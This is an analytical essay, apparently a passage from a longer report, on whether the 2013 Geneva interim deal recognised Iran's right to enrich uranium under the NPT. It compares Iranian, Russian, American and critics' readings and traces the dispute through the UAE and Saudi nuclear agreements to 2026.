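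Zarif told reporters that "in two distinct places" the text referred very clearly to the continuation of Iran's enrichment programme, now and in any future agreement, according to Al-Monitor. In ISNA's *No nuclear center to be shut down, says Iran's Zarif* (2013), he identified the places as the sections on goals and on the final step, which both contain the phrase "mutually defined enrichment programme". This claim is easy to defend because it concerns a programme rather than a right. But at his press conference in Geneva the same day, he also said, in MEMRI's translation, that the most important result was official recognition of the right to enrich. Within hours, Kerry denied on American television that the deal recognised such a right.

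### Why acceptance looked like acknowledgement

Rouhani and Zarif both thought Iran had the right to enrich uranium with or without the plan. Rouhani said in his broadcast that Iran already had the right as a member of the NPT, but that recognition by the world powers was "politically valuable". The phrase comes from an official Iranian account, Scoop's *Iranian Nation displays, threat will not work* (2013). Zarif and Araghchi also said that the plan was not legally binding, and Araghchi compared it to a political declaration. On their account, the six powers had made a political concession about a legal right that Iran already held.

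Zarif had said before the last round that he expected other countries to respect the right but that they did not have to recognise it. He explained the difference to students at Tehran University in December, in a speech that Mansharof and colleagues translate. If somebody announces, "I recognize your right to live," the listener already had that right and would have it without the announcement. He needs the other person to let him live. Similarly, other countries respect a right to enrich by letting Iran enrich, and a formal statement adds little.

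Since 2006 the Security Council had required Iran to stop all enrichment, and in Muscat in 2012 the Americans were still telling Iran to import its fuel. In Geneva in 2013 the six powers accepted a plan under which centrifuges kept running at Natanz and Fordow and would have a place in the final settlement. Zarif told Iranian television that six countries had agreed for the first time that enrichment was part of the solution. The six powers could still say that Iran enriched only with their permission, but Iran's government had good reason to tell its public that they had given up the main point.

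The Iranian negotiators also pointed to words they had kept out of the text. Zarif said the Americans had tried for two weeks to insert "in practice" and "if agreed", and that Iran had got both removed. He did not explain the first phrase, which may have been meant to present enrichment as an existing fact. The second might have allowed a final agreement with no enrichment. Without it, Iran could maintain that only the terms of enrichment remained open. Araghchi recalled that the two sides had spent hours on the word "involve", which he took to mean that the final step would undoubtedly include an enrichment programme. Both men were defending their own agreement at home, but their recollections fit the text, which includes "involve" and omits "if agreed".

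Iranian leaders cared more about this principle than about the limits set for the first six months. Two days after the agreement, Rouhani tweeted that it mattered for the principles agreed, not for what would happen in those months, as The Hill's *Iran's president claims victory in nuke deal* (2013) reported. His officials expected the programme to grow. Salehi said that Iran needed fuel for five large reactors, though it had one, and that it would take seven or eight years to equip Natanz with the 50,000 centrifuges needed to supply a single reactor. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges at the time, fewer than half of them enriching. Araghchi pointed to the plan's last sentence, on equal treatment with other non-nuclear-weapon states, and said that there would be no restrictions of any kind once the final step had been fully carried out. If the restrictions were going to end, Iran could accept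 idling some cascades for half a year.

### Russia, the Non-Aligned Movement and Joyner

Russia, one of the six governments that had negotiated the plan with Iran, was the most important to support Iran's account. On 24 November its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told reporters in Geneva that the parties now agreed they had to recognise Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy, including enrichment, provided that the programme and the open questions about it came under the strictest IAEA control. He called recognition the ultimate objective but said the document already recorded it, according to Interfax's *P5+1 ready to recognize Iran's right to enrich uranium* (2013). In December, beside Zarif in Tehran, he listed the right to enrich among the results of Geneva, at least according to the Iranian news agency Tasnim's *Russia Says Geneva Deal Confirms Iran's Enrichment Right*.

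Lavrov's support shows that Iran did not invent its reading for a domestic audience. It is weaker evidence of what the six powers agreed among themselves, because Russia had held this view before the talks and wanted to see it in the plan. Lavrov described the same conditional recognition as Russia's approach "for many years" in Interfax's *Recognizing Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy should be condition* (2013), five days before the agreement.

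During the same visit to Tehran, Rouhani told Lavrov that countries presenting a different interpretation of the deal would damage mutual trust, according to Tasnim's *Iran's President Cautions against Wrong Interpretations of Geneva Deal*. The wording let both sides keep their interpretations, but Rouhani had begun to treat the American one as a breach of good faith rather than let anyone make his own reading.

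The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that includes Iran, shares Iran's claim about the treaty. Its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered at the NPT review conference in May 2026, reaffirmed a "sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle for peaceful purposes", which is more explicit than anything in Action 47. Since the group makes up well over half of the treaty's membership, Iran can fairly call its reading of Article IV the more common one. However, the group's support does not strengthen the claim that the six powers acknowledged the right, because the statement does not mention the 2013 plan and Iran was the only member of the group that took part in the Geneva talks.

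Joyner defended both claims in his Arms Control Law post the day after the agreement. He thought Zarif was "essentially correct" that the NPT provides for a right that includes enrichment, and he argued that this right has legal consequences for other states and even for the Security Council. He conceded that Iran had apparently failed to get the explicit recognition it wanted. But he argued that the last sentence of the plan implicitly recognised Iranian enrichment, because Iran was to be treated like other non-nuclear-weapon states, many of which keep the ability to make their own fuel.

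Joyner also noticed that the position of the Council's permanent members was inconsistent, because they had agreed with Iran on a future that included enrichment while their own resolutions still ordered Iran to stop. He concluded that the Council would have to withdraw those orders for the negotiations to make progress, and in 2015 it provided for ending them. Joyner is a partisan in this debate, and in *Iran's Nuclear Program and International Law* he accuses Western governments and the IAEA of warping the law. But his prediction was good, and it did not depend on his view of the right to enrich.

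### The claim in 2025 and 2026

On 18 October 2025, the day Resolution 2231 was due to expire, Iran's foreign ministry announced that other governments had to treat its nuclear programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state, and that Iran had no obligations beyond those in the NPT, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The first demand closely follows the last sentence of the 2013 plan, in which the six powers promised Iran equal treatment at the end of a final agreement. France, Germany and the United Kingdom maintained that they had restored the earlier resolutions three weeks before, which Iran rejects.

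In 2026 Iran stated its claim more broadly and relied less on agreements with the six powers. On 19 March, less than three weeks after the United States and Israel began a new round of strikes, it submitted a working paper to the NPT review conference. In the paper, which Pandey quotes, Iran cited the final documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 conferences as support for a right to all peaceful nuclear activities, "including enrichment and reprocessing", and asked states to uphold it "without any condition or discrimination". The 2010 document ties the right to the treaty's promises about weapons and inspection, so it does not support the words "without any condition". Lavrov's 2013 formula also had conditions.

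Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the conference on 29 April that Iran had an "inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle" and that the United States was unlawfully forcing it to give that up. His speech, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi* (2026), mentioned neither the 2013 plan nor the 2015 deal. A few days later, Iran's mission to the United Nations said the law sets no limit on the level of enrichment so long as the IAEA supervises it, according to TRT World. Salehi had claimed the same freedom in 2013. The NPT indeed contains no percentage limit. But Iran had cut its ties with the IAEA and ended inspections after the strikes of June 2025, so under its own condition of IAEA supervision, its past enrichment to 60% is easier to defend than any enrichment it might carry out without inspectors.

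That autumn, Russia and Iran were still repeating the claim. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the IAEA, dismissed an American call for Iran to abandon its nuclear programme and spoke of Iran's "inalienable right" to pursue one (Press TV, *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon 'inalienable right'*, 2026). Three weeks later, Gholamhossein Darzi defended Iran's position at the General Assembly (Press TV, *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran's right to nuclear energy*, 2026).

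### "Rights gained under this resolution"

One Iranian statement is hard to reconcile with this position. On 20 October 2025 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, told his weekly briefing that "the rights gained under this resolution, such as enrichment", still stood after Resolution 2231 had ended. In the same briefing he called the 2015 deal "a temporary and conditional understanding", according to Iran International's *Iran says UN Resolution 2231 has formally ended* (2025). If Iran had held an inalienable right to enrich for decades, it could not have gained that right in 2015. If it did gain the right under the resolution, an opponent will ask why the right should outlast the resolution.

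Baghaei may have spoken loosely, since the ministry's written statement two days earlier had based Iran's position on the NPT alone. A better reply uses Rouhani's 2013 distinction between having a right and having other governments recognise it. On this view, the right to enrich came from the treaty, so it existed before Resolution 2231 and would survive the resolution's expiry. In 2015 Iran gained the Security Council's endorsement of a deal under which it enriched, and an end to the Council's demands that it stop.

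The reply makes Baghaei's sentence consistent with the rest of Iran's position, but one of the two gains may not have lasted. Iran can still cite the Council's endorsement as a historical fact. It remains released from the suspension demands only if the European governments failed to restore them. The reply also requires "rights gained" to mean "rights acknowledged", so Baghaei's statement can't independently support Iran's reading. It assumes that the governments that endorsed the deal were acknowledging a right, which the United States had denied doing since the morning of the Geneva agreement.

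## The American reading: a programme was accepted, not a right

American officials denied that the NPT gave any country a right to enrich uranium. They also denied that the six powers had acknowledged such a right in 2013, when they accepted an Iranian enrichment programme. The second denial does not depend on the first, because a government can sign an agreement without acknowledging a right its partner has. Somebody who accepts Iran's reading of Article IV could therefore still agree with the Americans that the six powers did not acknowledge the right in Geneva.

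### What Article IV leaves out

Christopher Ford, who had worked on treaty compliance at the State Department under President George W. Bush, argued the American case from the text of Article IV, which protects "research, production and use" of nuclear energy. In *Obama's chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights*, Ford (2009) reads this as a right to nuclear energy itself, not to whichever technology a country wants to use to get it. He also doubts that the drafters had technology rights in mind. On his reading, a country that buys its reactor fuel abroad exercises the right in full.

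In *NPT Article IV*, a statement for the United States at the 2005 review conference, Ford (2005) argued that the phrase "fullest possible exchange" in the article's second paragraph implies that the exchange of nuclear technology has limits. Suppliers must not help anybody build a bomb, so they have to judge each sale, and no party can demand a particular technology from them. The same reasoning weakens Iran's argument from Article III, because letting states sell enrichment equipment under safeguards does not entitle other states to buy it.

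Ford acknowledged in that speech that the treaty does not address whether even a fully compliant state has a right to the whole fuel cycle. The senior official who briefed reporters in November 2013 took the same position. The official added that it applied to every country, "not just Iran", and that the United States had held it for as long as Iran had claimed the right, according to Daily Alert.

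American statements had not always been consistent. By Ford's account, an Energy Department publication in the Bush years endorsed Iran's legal interpretation, and the State Department added to the confusion with a clarification it sent to Congress in late 2007. In July 2009 Hillary Clinton told Iran on American television that it did not have "the right to have the full enrichment and reprocessing cycle". Ford thought this was correct, because the Security Council's suspension demands were enough to make it true, but evasive, because Clinton had avoided the question of whether Iran had the right before the Council acted.

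### What a breach costs

*What Does Article IV Mean?*, a 2008 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, separates the question of how far the right to nuclear energy extends from the question of whether a country keeps that right after violating its safeguards agreement. The United States argued both that Iran never had a right to enrich uranium and that, if it had, it lost that right by violating its safeguards agreement.

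*Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013), a critical post on Arms Control Law, sets out the argument from breach. On this argument, a country that violates its safeguards agreement (the CSA of the title) breaches Article III of the NPT, which invalidates its rights under Article IV. According to the post, officials of the nuclear-weapon states used this reasoning to justify not recognising Iran's right and to stop suppliers from helping it.

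The step from Article III to Article IV is the weakest, because Article IV requires conformity only with Articles I and II. When Ford quoted that condition in 2005, he had to add "as well as with Article III". The 2010 review conference gave him some support by including Article III in its version of the condition.

Ford also argued that a pattern of safeguards violations can be evidence that a country has broken Article II, its promise not to seek weapons. Article IV does mention Article II, so this argument does not need the missing words. His warning signs include undeclared facilities, front companies, systematic deception of inspectors, and a programme that makes much more sense for weapons than for civil use. In *Secretary Kerry's Remarks After P5+1 Talks in Geneva*, Kerry (2013) pointed to one of these signs, a "secret, multi-centrifuge mountain hideaway", meaning Fordow. Ford described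 such signs as indicating only a possible violation.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a Belgian nuclear scientist who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, took a milder position that is probably easier to defend. A few weeks before the Geneva talks, he told an Iranian website that a state in full compliance has a right to enrich uranium and that the NPT sets no limit on the level, though he added that he was not a lawyer (Goldschmidt 2013, *Iran Should Ratify Additional Protocol*). Iran, however, had violated its safeguards agreement. In his view, the NPT would not guarantee Iran's right again until the IAEA's board had concluded that Iran had declared all its past and present nuclear material and activities, and that they were exclusively peaceful.

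Goldschmidt thus contradicted the American claim that no country has the right, but he supported the American conclusion that Iran does not have it. His test answers the complaint of discrimination, because it applies equally to Iran, Japan and Germany. It also gives Iran a way to regain the right, which an argument from the treaty's silence does not.

Iran has not passed that test since the board first found it in noncompliance in September 2005. It came closest in December 2015, when the board closed its consideration of the outstanding questions about Iran's past work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). But the board did not find that Iran had declared everything, and on 12 June 2025 it found Iran in noncompliance again. An Iranian lawyer would reply that Goldschmidt's condition is not in Article IV, and that a board of 35 governments should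 not decide when a country may exercise an inalienable right.

### Neither forbidden nor guaranteed

The treaty does not mention enrichment. The United States held that enrichment is not prohibited, but that other governments are free to oppose it. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), a Washington research institute, similarly found no explicit right to enrichment technology and no specific prohibition on having it, and said that the rules had evolved through negotiation and custom.

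American officials could hardly have argued that the NPT bans enrichment by not mentioning it, because that would contradict Foster's 1968 testimony and put Germany, Japan and the other non-nuclear-weapon states that enrich in breach. In Geneva, Kerry said Iran should find it easy to do "the things that other nations do who enrich" and so prove its programme peaceful.

Russia draws a different conclusion from the treaty's silence on enrichment. Its delegate Mikhail Kondratenkov told the 2026 review conference that the treaty contains no restrictions on developing the fuel cycle or on the level of enrichment (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). Ford could accept much of that as a description of the text, but he would deny that the treaty stops anyone from restricting enrichment by other means. He listed export controls, sanctions and the interception of cargoes as consistent with Article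 IV.

The opening words of Article IV help both sides. An analysis published by the Arms Control Association notes that many treaties contain a clause like this, which leaves existing rights as they were, and contrasts it with the direct commands of Articles I to III. If Article IV does this, the Americans are right that it creates no right to enrich. But it would also leave any earlier right untouched, as Iran argues, and the treaty's silence can't show that there was none. The senior official's conclusion that "we don't believe it is inherently there" therefore doesn't follow from the treaty being "silent".

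### What Kerry said about the plan

Kerry told reporters in Geneva early on 24 November 2013, shortly after the parties reached agreement, that the first step "does not say that Iran has a right to enrichment", whatever "interpretive comments" anyone might make. He added that there was no such right "within the four corners of the NPT", meaning in the treaty's text. Later that day he told ABC that "there is no inherent right to enrich" (Davenport 2014, *Myths and Misconceptions*). This claim was broader because it also denied a right from any source outside the treaty.

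The official who briefed reporters from Washington that night was more careful, saying "we do not recognize a right for Iran to enrich uranium", according to the White House transcript. Zarif had said a week earlier that the right needed no recognition, so he could accept this wording but not Kerry's statements, which denied that the right existed.

Kerry was correct about the text of the plan. That left the question of why the United States had agreed to an enrichment programme if it thought Iran had no right to one. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association answered that acknowledging a programme "is not the same as acknowledging that a treaty affords a 'right'". Similarly, a city council that finds traders selling on the pavement may accept the market and agree with them on the number of stalls and the opening hours, without conceding that they were entitled to sell there.

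Goldschmidt (2012) had proposed something similar eighteen months earlier in *The Iranian Nuclear Issue*. He thought Iran could no longer be persuaded to suspend enrichment, as it might have been in 2003. He suggested that the permanent members of the Security Council impose no further UN sanctions while Iran enriched below 5% and accepted much wider inspection, even though such enrichment would contravene five binding resolutions. He called this a "major concession". To make a concession is to give up something one was entitled to insist on, so on his account the six powers could tolerate Iranian enrichment without admitting that Iran had always been entitled to it.

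Two days after the agreement, Kerry (2013) recorded a message about it for the American public. He spoke of making sure that "the nuclear program that they do have" would be entirely peaceful, and did not mention any right.

Kerry claimed too much when he told reporters in Geneva that enrichment "might or might not" come out of the negotiations, as though the parties had left open whether Iran would enrich at all. Global Issues' *U.S. Officials Hint at Reservations on Final Nuclear Deal* (2013) reported that officials in Washington similarly kept discussing whether there could be a final agreement, not how to reach one. But the plan's words "would involve" are evidence against this view, and Davenport, who was defending the administration, wrote that the parties had already agreed Iran would keep a programme. Her version of the American reading fits the text better than Kerry's.

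### Why the Americans would not use the word

The Americans were ready to let centrifuges run at Natanz and Fordow but refused to call this a "right", mainly because a right under Article IV would belong to all the treaty's parties. Ford warned that conceding it would entitle every country to go "right up to the edge of producing nuclear weapons". Making the uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of building a simple bomb, and a government that has enough of either can expel the inspectors and build one fairly quickly. An agreement about Iran's programme, by contrast, gives no such entitlement to Saudi Arabia or Egypt. Even so, Goldschmidt noted that some American specialists opposed tolerating enrichment below 5% because Iran's neighbours would demand the same "rights".

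The United States had tried for years to keep the number of enriching countries small. In February 2004 President Bush announced US support for refusing enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* defended this as a use of the discretion that Article IV leaves to suppliers. Ford presented the same policy to the 2005 conference and offered reliable fuel at reasonable prices to compliant countries that did without such plants. He said that more than 170 parties had already decided they did not need the technology.

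The policy fits poorly with the words "without discrimination" in Article IV, since it treats countries that built their plants early differently from those that did not. Ford denied that it discriminated, arguing that a country with guaranteed fuel would lose nothing. Iran had more reason than most countries to doubt the guarantee, because its foreign suppliers had cut it off after 1979.

Recognising a right would also have undermined export controls. At the 2015 NPT review conference, Iran's delegate, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, claimed an inalienable right to a full national fuel cycle and argued that unilateral export controls on goods with both civil and military uses therefore violate the NPT. Ford recounts the speech in New Paradigms Forum's *The 2015 NPT Review Conference and the Nonproliferation Regime* and objects that it adds words to Article IV that the drafters never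 wrote. American officials expected other governments to base this kind of argument on the word "right".

The 2013 plan required no change in American law, but it did require Congress to hold off on new sanctions. The White House had promised Iran that there would be no new nuclear-related sanctions for six months, "to the extent permissible within our political system". At Kerry's press conference, a reporter said that Republican senators were already issuing statements that the deal was not good enough, and asked how he could be sure of a majority. Kerry, a former senator who had voted for the sanctions, replied that he looked forward to explaining the agreement to Congress. Some policymakers in Washington wanted Iran's programme dismantled completely. Kerry could tell them that the limits were temporary and the sanctions relief reversible, but he could not have described a right to enrich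 as temporary or reversible.

He could also have told them that accepting some enrichment was not new. According to Davenport, Clinton told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2011 that Iran should be able to enrich under safeguards once it had resolved the concerns about its programme. This was a conditional offer for a later date, which explains how American diplomats could still tell the Iranians in Muscat in 2012 to import their fuel.

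### London, Paris and Berlin

France, Germany and the United Kingdom were at least as strict as the United States about Iranian enrichment, from their 2005 fuel offer to the procedure they began in August 2025 to restore the suspension demands.

The three governments also shared the American argument based on Iran's breach of its obligations. At the opening of the 2026 review conference, the United States argued that Iran's noncompliance should disqualify it from holding office there, and all three supported the objection, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026).

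They were less outspoken on the meaning of Article IV. The European Union's *EU Statement* to the same conference, made on behalf of France and Germany among others, reaffirmed support for the "inalienable right" to nuclear energy in the treaty's own words, which fit either reading. The United Kingdom's *National Statement for Main Committee 3* (2026) referred to ensuring that all parties could benefit from civil nuclear technology. Neither wording amounts to the American claim that no country has a right to enrich. Germany has an obvious reason to be cautious. It has an enrichment plant but no nuclear weapons, so the American claim applies to it as much as to Iran.

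### From a cap to zero enrichment

When the United States and Iran resumed talks in April 2025, President Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, at first suggested a cap on enrichment, telling Fox News on 14 April that Iran did not need to enrich above 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 deal. The next day he said that Iran must stop and eliminate enrichment, and zero enrichment became the American demand. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Trump said he wanted Iran to have "no enrichment", according to a CBS News report quoted in Political Wire's *Vance Seems to Soften Iran Nuclear Demands* (2026).

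By the autumn the demand was less clear. Vice President JD Vance told Reuters on 6 October that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity to end the war (Bogage, *Exclusive-In interview, US Vice President Vance says Iran must cut enrichment*, 2026). He may have been giving up the demand for zero enrichment or only describing a first step towards it. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) left both readings open. Vance did not mention the NPT. He argued from need, asking why a country that did not want a weapon would need uranium enriched to 60%. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal with Iran and told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

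The legal claim changed much less than the policy. In a general speech on 29 April, Christopher Yeaw, the American delegate to the 2026 review conference, accused Iran of a "flagrant violation of Article III" but did not mention a right to enrich (Yeaw, 2026, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*). About a week later, according to Sokolski's *Can the NPT keep nuclear weapons from spreading?*, Yeaw told the conference that there was no "inalienable right" to enrich uranium and called such rights "imaginary". The tone was harsher than in 2013, but the senior official in Geneva had also said that no country had the right. If enrichment in Iran depends on American consent, one administration can give that consent and the next can refuse it without either changing its reading of the treaty.

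Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who runs a nonproliferation institute, wants governments to change their legal position and interpret the NPT as prohibiting any state without nuclear weapons from making nuclear fuel. He thought Yeaw had adopted this interpretation. Yeaw's reported words do not go that far, since a government can deny that something is a right without holding that it is illegal.

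Saudi Arabia may be a harder test of the American position than Iran has been. In a covering letter to *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel* (Sokolski and Squassoni, 2025), Sokolski credited the Trump administration with drawing a line against enrichment in Iran, then asked whether it would help the Saudis enrich, as Energy Secretary Chris Wright had suggested that April. An American-backed plant in Saudi Arabia would be consistent with the claim that no country has a right to enrich, because the Saudis would be enriching under an agreement, but it would be much harder to reconcile with the policy of discouraging enrichment everywhere.

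## The critics' reading: a right was conceded in practice

Israel's government, some members of the US Congress and several analysts thought the American distinction between a programme and a right made little practical difference. The six powers had stopped insisting that Iran halt enrichment, and had agreed to a programme whose limits would eventually expire. These critics thought this conceded the right in practice, even though the text did not say so. Their view is consistent with everything Kerry said about the plan's wording.

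### From suspension to a commercial programme

The critics' argument begins with the Security Council's demands that Iran suspend enrichment. Dore Gold, a former Israeli ambassador to the United Nations, wrote before the Geneva agreement that binding Council resolutions had already prohibited Iran from enriching. He therefore called it "completely unnecessary and unwarranted" for the West to acknowledge a right. He also thought it dangerous, because enrichment at any level would make it hard to be certain that Iran was not working toward a weapon.

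When the plan came out, the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Geneva Agreement between the P5+1 and Iran 24 Nov 2013* described it as the first international recognition of Iran's enrichment programme since negotiations began in 2003. The ministry objected that Iran would keep enriching in both the first and final steps, contrary to the Security Council's policy of full suspension. It wrote of recognising a "program", as the Americans did, and did not mention a right.

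Michael Singh, who had worked on the Middle East at the National Security Council under President George W. Bush, thought the change had begun earlier. In October 2009 the six powers proposed that Iran send low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor. In the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Zero Enrichment in Iran*, Singh read that offer as tacit acceptance that Iran would keep enriching to 5% or less. He argued that the 2013 plan completed the shift and that it "all but concedes that Iran will be permitted to enrich in perpetuity".

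The words "in perpetuity" depend on what would happen when the limits ended. Gold complained in *Conflicting Expectations from the Geneva Document between the P5+1 and Iran* (Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, 2013) that Iran would not always be under international restrictions. A commentary on Middle East Transparent argued that the phrase "for a period to be agreed upon" made the quarrel over a right to enrich a "faux argument", since any limits would be temporary. Both assumed the phrase applied to the limits and not to the programme itself, though the 2013 text left this unclear.

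The 2015 deal settled that point in Iran's favour, which is the critics' best evidence. According to its preface, the initial limits "will be followed by a gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace", of Iran's nuclear programme, "including its enrichment activities, to a commercial programme". *Iran Deal*, an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified this sentence as the key to the whole agreement and listed when the main restrictions would end.

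| Time from the start of the deal | What would change |
|---|---|
| About 8 years | Iran could begin building two advanced centrifuge models, and soon afterwards test up to 30 of each |
| 10 years | The cap of 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at Natanz would end |
| 15 years | The caps of 3.67% on enrichment and 300 kilograms on the stock would end, as would the ban on enriching anywhere but Natanz |
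| 20 years | Inspectors' surveillance of centrifuge manufacture would end |
| 25 years | Monitoring of uranium ore would end |

A commercial programme would be far larger than anything Iran had in 2013. On Holdren's figures, a plant able to fuel one large reactor could instead supply about fifteen simple bombs a year. Iran would still be bound by its NPT obligations, and would face stricter inspections if its parliament ratified them. The sentence also requires the programme to be "consistent with international non-proliferation norms", and an American lawyer could argue that those norms discourage enrichment. But that argument is awkward to make because the same sentence lists enrichment among the activities that are to grow.

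Other evidence is weaker. MEMRI claimed that Wendy Sherman had "confirmed the Iranian interpretation" when she spoke to journalists in Jerusalem in February 2014. She said she would prefer zero enrichment but thought it "not likely", and that if Iran did have a programme at the end of the talks, it would be small and thoroughly verified. She was forecasting the outcome of the negotiations, not acknowledging a right. Her remarks do undercut Kerry's suggestion three months earlier that the talks "might or might not" lead to enrichment, since his chief negotiator was already planning for it as the likely outcome.

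Gold also thought that vague wording favoured Iran. As Iran's chief negotiator in 2003, Rouhani had avoided defining the "suspension" that Iran promised to France, Germany and the United Kingdom. A narrow definition only required Iran to stop feeding gas into centrifuges, while a broad one would also have covered centrifuge research and uranium conversion, and Iran built its conversion plant at Isfahan during the talks. Gold feared that this would happen again, and quoted Zarif telling Iranian television the day after the Geneva agreement that the two sides might conclude that the programme's dimensions "must be expanded". In early December Zarif told students that Iran could return to 20% enrichment within 24 hours. Those remarks show that Iran meant to keep its options open, but the precise limits of the first step still bound it for the six months.

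### What the Emirates had promised

If the six powers had conceded a right in practice, other countries would probably claim it too. Singh predicted that the United States would be denying its allies a technology it had allowed an adversary with a record of breaking the NPT, and that enrichment would probably spread. He named the United Arab Emirates, which had promised not to enrich.

The Emirates made that promise in a 2009 agreement with the United States. American law requires such an agreement, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before significant nuclear trade with another country. Article 7 of the U.S. government's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) bars the Emirates from having enrichment or reprocessing plants, or carrying out related activities, on their territory. President Obama told Congress that no American partner had accepted such an obligation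 in a 123 agreement before. The Emirates also banned enrichment in their own nuclear law that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

Article 12 of the agreement uses the NPT's language to leave the "inalienable right" to nuclear energy untouched, and adds the Article III safeguards, which Article IV of the treaty doesn't mention. The Emirates therefore gave up enrichment for the agreement's 30-year term without either government having to decide whether the Emirates had a right to it.

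Obama also told Congress that the Emirates would get terms at least as good as those in any American nuclear cooperation agreement with another Middle Eastern country that had no nuclear weapons. On its face, this promise did not cover the 2013 plan or the 2015 deal, which were settlements of a dispute rather than cooperation agreements. The Emirates could complain that Iran had received better terms, but could not easily use the promise to demand the same treatment. The 2015 deal also included a provision that it set no precedent, though the Bipartisan Policy Center thought the Emirates would "have reason to demand the same right".

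Two months after that deal, Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, had said his country "no longer felt bound" by its agreement. In Royce's account, the ambassador told him that America's worst enemy had "achieved this right to enrich" and that America's friends would now want it. CBS News' *After Iran nuke deal, another country shows new interest in uranium* reported that the remarks came from a telephone call. Otaiba later said at the Brookings Institution that "we are not planning to change our position", according to the Arms Control Association's *UAE Still Committed to Nuclear Pact*.

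He returned to the subject in 2021, when the United States was considering rejoining the 2015 deal. In Algemeiner's *UAE Official Says US in Driver’s Seat for Stronger Iran Deal* (2021), he asked what would stop another country in the region from saying "I want the same deal that the Iranians got". The Emirates thus used the precedent to argue for stricter terms for Iran, not to seek centrifuges for themselves, and they kept their promise. According to Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, the Emirati and Taiwanese agreements were still the only two of 26 American agreements in September 2026 that met the so-called gold standard of forgoing enrichment and reprocessing.

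### Saudi Arabia's agreement

Saudi Arabia fits the prediction better, although its interest began before the Geneva talks. Saudi officials had repeatedly said since 2011 that they would match Iran's capabilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage*. After the 2015 deal, their best-known statements were about weapons. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in March 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Foreign Minister Adel al-Jubeir repeated the point that June, and a later foreign minister said in 2022 that "all bets are off" if Iran got an operational weapon. In these statements, the officials did not claim a right that the six powers had given Iran.

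In 2023 Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said that the kingdom planned to develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle" and would produce low-enriched uranium for its own use and for export. *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, a briefing by the American advocacy group J Street, says that Saudi Arabia has insisted on keeping its full enrichment rights as a party to the NPT. Iran makes the same argument from Article IV of the treaty, and Saudi Arabia could have made it even if the Geneva talks had never taken place.

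The United States and Saudi Arabia announced in November 2025 that they had finished negotiating a 123 agreement, and their energy ministers signed it the following July. According to the Arms Control Association's analysis of the text that the Trump administration sent to Congress on 24 August 2026, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only "if the parties agree in writing", after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would at first be limited to 5%, and the limit could rise to 20% after a further study. Both figures are above the 3.67% that the 2015 deal allowed Iran.

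Analysts disagree about how far this commits the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* reads the text as confirming that Washington will support a Saudi decision to enrich. Menton points out that the text doesn't oblige the United States to supply any sensitive technology, and thinks the study may only postpone the question. The requirement of written consent favours her reading. She still considers it "highly anomalous" for the United States even to contemplate helping Saudi Arabia enrich.

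American officials played down the prospect of Saudi enrichment. Trump posted that "There will be no enrichment of material!", and Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was no reason to bring enrichment to the kingdom in the near term, because "They don't even have a nuclear reactor yet". But two side letters remain confidential. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study ended with a recommendation against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment after ten years, alone or with another supplier. If that is correct, the Saudis obtained a restriction with an end date, which is close to what the critics objected to in Iran's case.

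As of 3 December 2026 the agreement had not taken effect but was expected to later that month, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Trump had said the agreement depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though its text contains no such condition. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November and could make the agreement harder to carry out.

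So an American ally did seek enrichment and got a route to it, as Singh expected. It is much harder to show that the concession to Iran was the reason. The Saudis had refused to renounce enrichment throughout more than a decade of talks, and the Trump administration wanted reactor sales and feared losing them to Russia or China. Iran also attacked nearly every country in the region in 2026, and the Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* expects the attacks to make Iran's neighbours consider their own nuclear deterrents. In November 2025 Trump dropped American opposition to enrichment in South Korea, which has no comparable rivalry with Iran.

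The Saudi agreement may do more to spread enrichment than the Iranian one did. The equal-terms clause in the Emirati agreement covers American cooperation agreements with other Middle Eastern states, so the Emirates could now ask to renegotiate. The Saudi agreement also gives Iran a new argument against the 15-to-20-year pause in its enrichment that Trump has suggested. The Arms Control Association thinks Iran is less likely to accept a long pause if Saudi Arabia might have enrichment technology after two years.

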